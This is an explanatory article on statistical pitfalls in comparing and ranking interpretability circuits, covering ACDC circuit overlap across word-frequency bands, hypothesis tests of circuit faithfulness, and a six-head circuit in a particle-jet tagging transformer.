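In the largest model, the index is 0.366 between circuits for common and rare words, and only 0.385 between two extractions from the same band. The low index between bands is therefore not by itself evidence that the model copies common and rare words in different ways. The gap between the last two columns is statistically significant in every model, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps, but only slightly more than repeating the extraction does.

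The researchers then tested whether the remaining differences affected performance. In the four larger models, circuits averaged 88 to 96% accuracy when copying words from their own band, and two or three percentage points less on words from other bands. Next, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. In the largest model, the added edges helped on every band, raising accuracy by 76 points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point.

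In the largest model, circuits transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the reverse. Those from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, but those from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Results on a second task, subject-verb agreement, are consistent with that explanation. Its rare-word circuits were not systematically larger, and the transfer difference was reversed in four of the five models.

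Tests like these could also miss real differences, so the researchers checked them on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. They had already confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components. The tests found differences in both structure and performance, which makes the finding of no specialisation on the copying task more convincing.

### Why different edges can do the same job

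Networks often have several routes for the same information. Suppose two edges carry the same signal and the next component needs only one of them. ACDC tests the first edge and removes it, because removing it has little effect while the second still works. Removing the second edge would now have a large effect, so ACDC keeps it. With a slightly different set of inputs, the effect of removing the first edge could be just above the threshold, and ACDC might then keep the first and drop the second.

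If a circuit needs three particular edges and one from each of five such pairs, it has eight edges. If the edge from each pair is chosen at random, two extracted circuits will share five or six edges on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.5, even though both perform the same computation.

Unnecessary edges also make circuits look different. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, only 1 to 2% of the edges found for a single band appeared in all three extractions from that band. Repeating the extraction and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs would remove much of this noise.

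The researchers tested the mechanism directly by replacing a model's activations at the final word with those from an input in a different band. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted activations at least 94% of the time, so the later layers could use activations from either band. This is much stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than overlap is, although the researchers tested only one position in one narrow task.

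The opposite mistake is also possible, because two circuits could have a Jaccard index of 1 and still pass along different features. An edge between two components can carry more than one feature. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that one attention head can carry quite different signals for different kinds of prompt while playing the same general role.

### Ranking a circuit's performance

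Researchers can test whether a circuit performs better than random circuits instead of comparing edges. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for this and applied them to two circuits built into a network and four found in trained transformers.

Three of the tests compare the circuit with an ideal. An ideal circuit scores higher than the full model about as often as it scores lower. Removing it makes the network's scores unrelated to its original scores. Each edge in the circuit matters more than edges from a random path added to it.

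| Circuit | Equivalent to the full model | Nothing relevant left after removal | No unnecessary edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by design | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Identifying an indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass on either of the first two tests means only that the researchers found no significant difference or relation. A poor circuit could therefore pass a test that has too little data, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often this happens.

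Another test ranks the circuit among 100 random ones by *faithfulness*, how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's scores. The circuit passes if its probability of beating a random circuit is significantly above 90%, which by a binomial calculation requires at least 96 wins out of 100.

The method of drawing random circuits matters here as well. If researchers pick edges at random, many may lead nowhere, so the circuit fails for a trivial reason. Shi and colleagues instead built random circuits from complete paths between the input and the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses edges picked at random without requiring them to connect, which makes the test easier to pass. All 75 of its circuits beat all 100 random ones.

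Real and random circuits also need to be run the same way. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges the algorithm removed. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. Random circuits would gain too, since 2,000 random edges would include at least one outgoing edge from most of that model's roughly 400 components.

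The four circuits found in trained models did well in the ranking test. The circuits for indirect objects and later years were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit this large can still lack edges that the task needs, which makes the result less surprising. If a task needs 50 particular edges, a circuit with a random 90% of all edges has only about a 0.5% chance of containing them all.

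Shi and colleagues also ranked the damage from removing each circuit. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing random circuits made of the model's other edges. When the random circuits could include any edges, the documentation circuit no longer stood out. Removing the circuit for indirect objects or the one for later years did more damage than removing every edge in the model. "Removing" an edge means giving it the signal from a corrupted input, so removing every edge produces the model's normal answer to that input, while removing only some edges mixes signals from two inputs. When the researchers set the signals to zero instead, removing these circuits no longer did more damage than removing every edge.

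A circuit that beats random circuits can also contain edges it doesn't need. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the later-year circuit and about 20% from the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Overlap calculated from the original circuits would give those edges the same weight as the ones that mattered.

### Six attention heads in a jet tagger

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. It distinguishes jets produced by top quarks from those produced by lighter quarks and gluons. The network has 16 attention heads in its main layers. The researchers zeroed each head's output in turn and chose the six heads whose removal reduced performance most.

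With only those six heads active, the network had an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full network. The researchers then tested 200 random sets of six heads, which averaged 0.869 with a standard deviation of 0.125. Eight of the 200 did at least as well as the chosen set. With the chosen set included, as in any permutation p-value, this gives

$$p=\frac{1+8}{200+1}=\frac{9}{201}\approx 0.045$$

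The rank is more informative than the distance from the mean. The chosen set is 0.67 standard deviations above the average, which would put it at about the 75th percentile of a normal distribution. But the actual distribution has a long tail of sets that perform badly, and the chosen set is at the 96th percentile.

The evidence that the set is special is still weak. Eight of the 200 random sets did as well, so around 320 of the 8,008 possible sets of six heads from 16 probably do too, with a plausible range of about 140 to 620. Two more successes among the 200 would have raised the p-value to 0.055. Rai and Ganguly point out that testing all 8,008 sets would give an exact rank. They take the result to mean that the network is somewhat redundant, and they don't claim that their circuit is the only good one.

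A single head may explain much of the ranking. One head in the first layer alone reaches an AUC of about 0.87, as high as the average random set of six. Only 3,003 of the 8,008 sets contain it. If every set that does as well as the circuit is among these, about 11% of the sets with that head do as well, and the circuit's other five heads no longer look unusual. Random sets that always include the strongest head would be a fairer baseline for the claim that all six belong together.

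Rai and Ganguly also report that the same six heads were the most important in five networks trained from different seeds, and take this as evidence that the circuit doesn't depend on the starting weights. But important heads, like matching neurons, needn't be in the same positions from one seed to the next. Even if every network had the same number of important heads in each layer, a second network would match the first's positions by chance only once in 96 tries. Four matches in a row suggest that the runs weren't independent. They may, for example, have shared their starting weights.

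The rank of 9 out of 201 is evidence that these six heads preserve more of the network's accuracy than most other sets of six, but it doesn't show which feature they respond to. A jet from a top quark usually has three prongs, or clusters of energy, two of which come from the decay of a W boson. A circuit could get a high AUC by detecting all three prongs or only the two from the W boson. Rai and Ganguly investigated this separately by training linear models to predict physical measurements from the network's activations. Measurements of two-prong structure were easier to predict than measurements of three-prong structure, but these models used whole layers rather than the six heads.

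Circuits in two jet taggers could therefore outperform every random circuit but detect different patterns. To check for this, researchers would need inputs that contain one pattern but not the other, such as jets with the two-prong pattern but no third prong.
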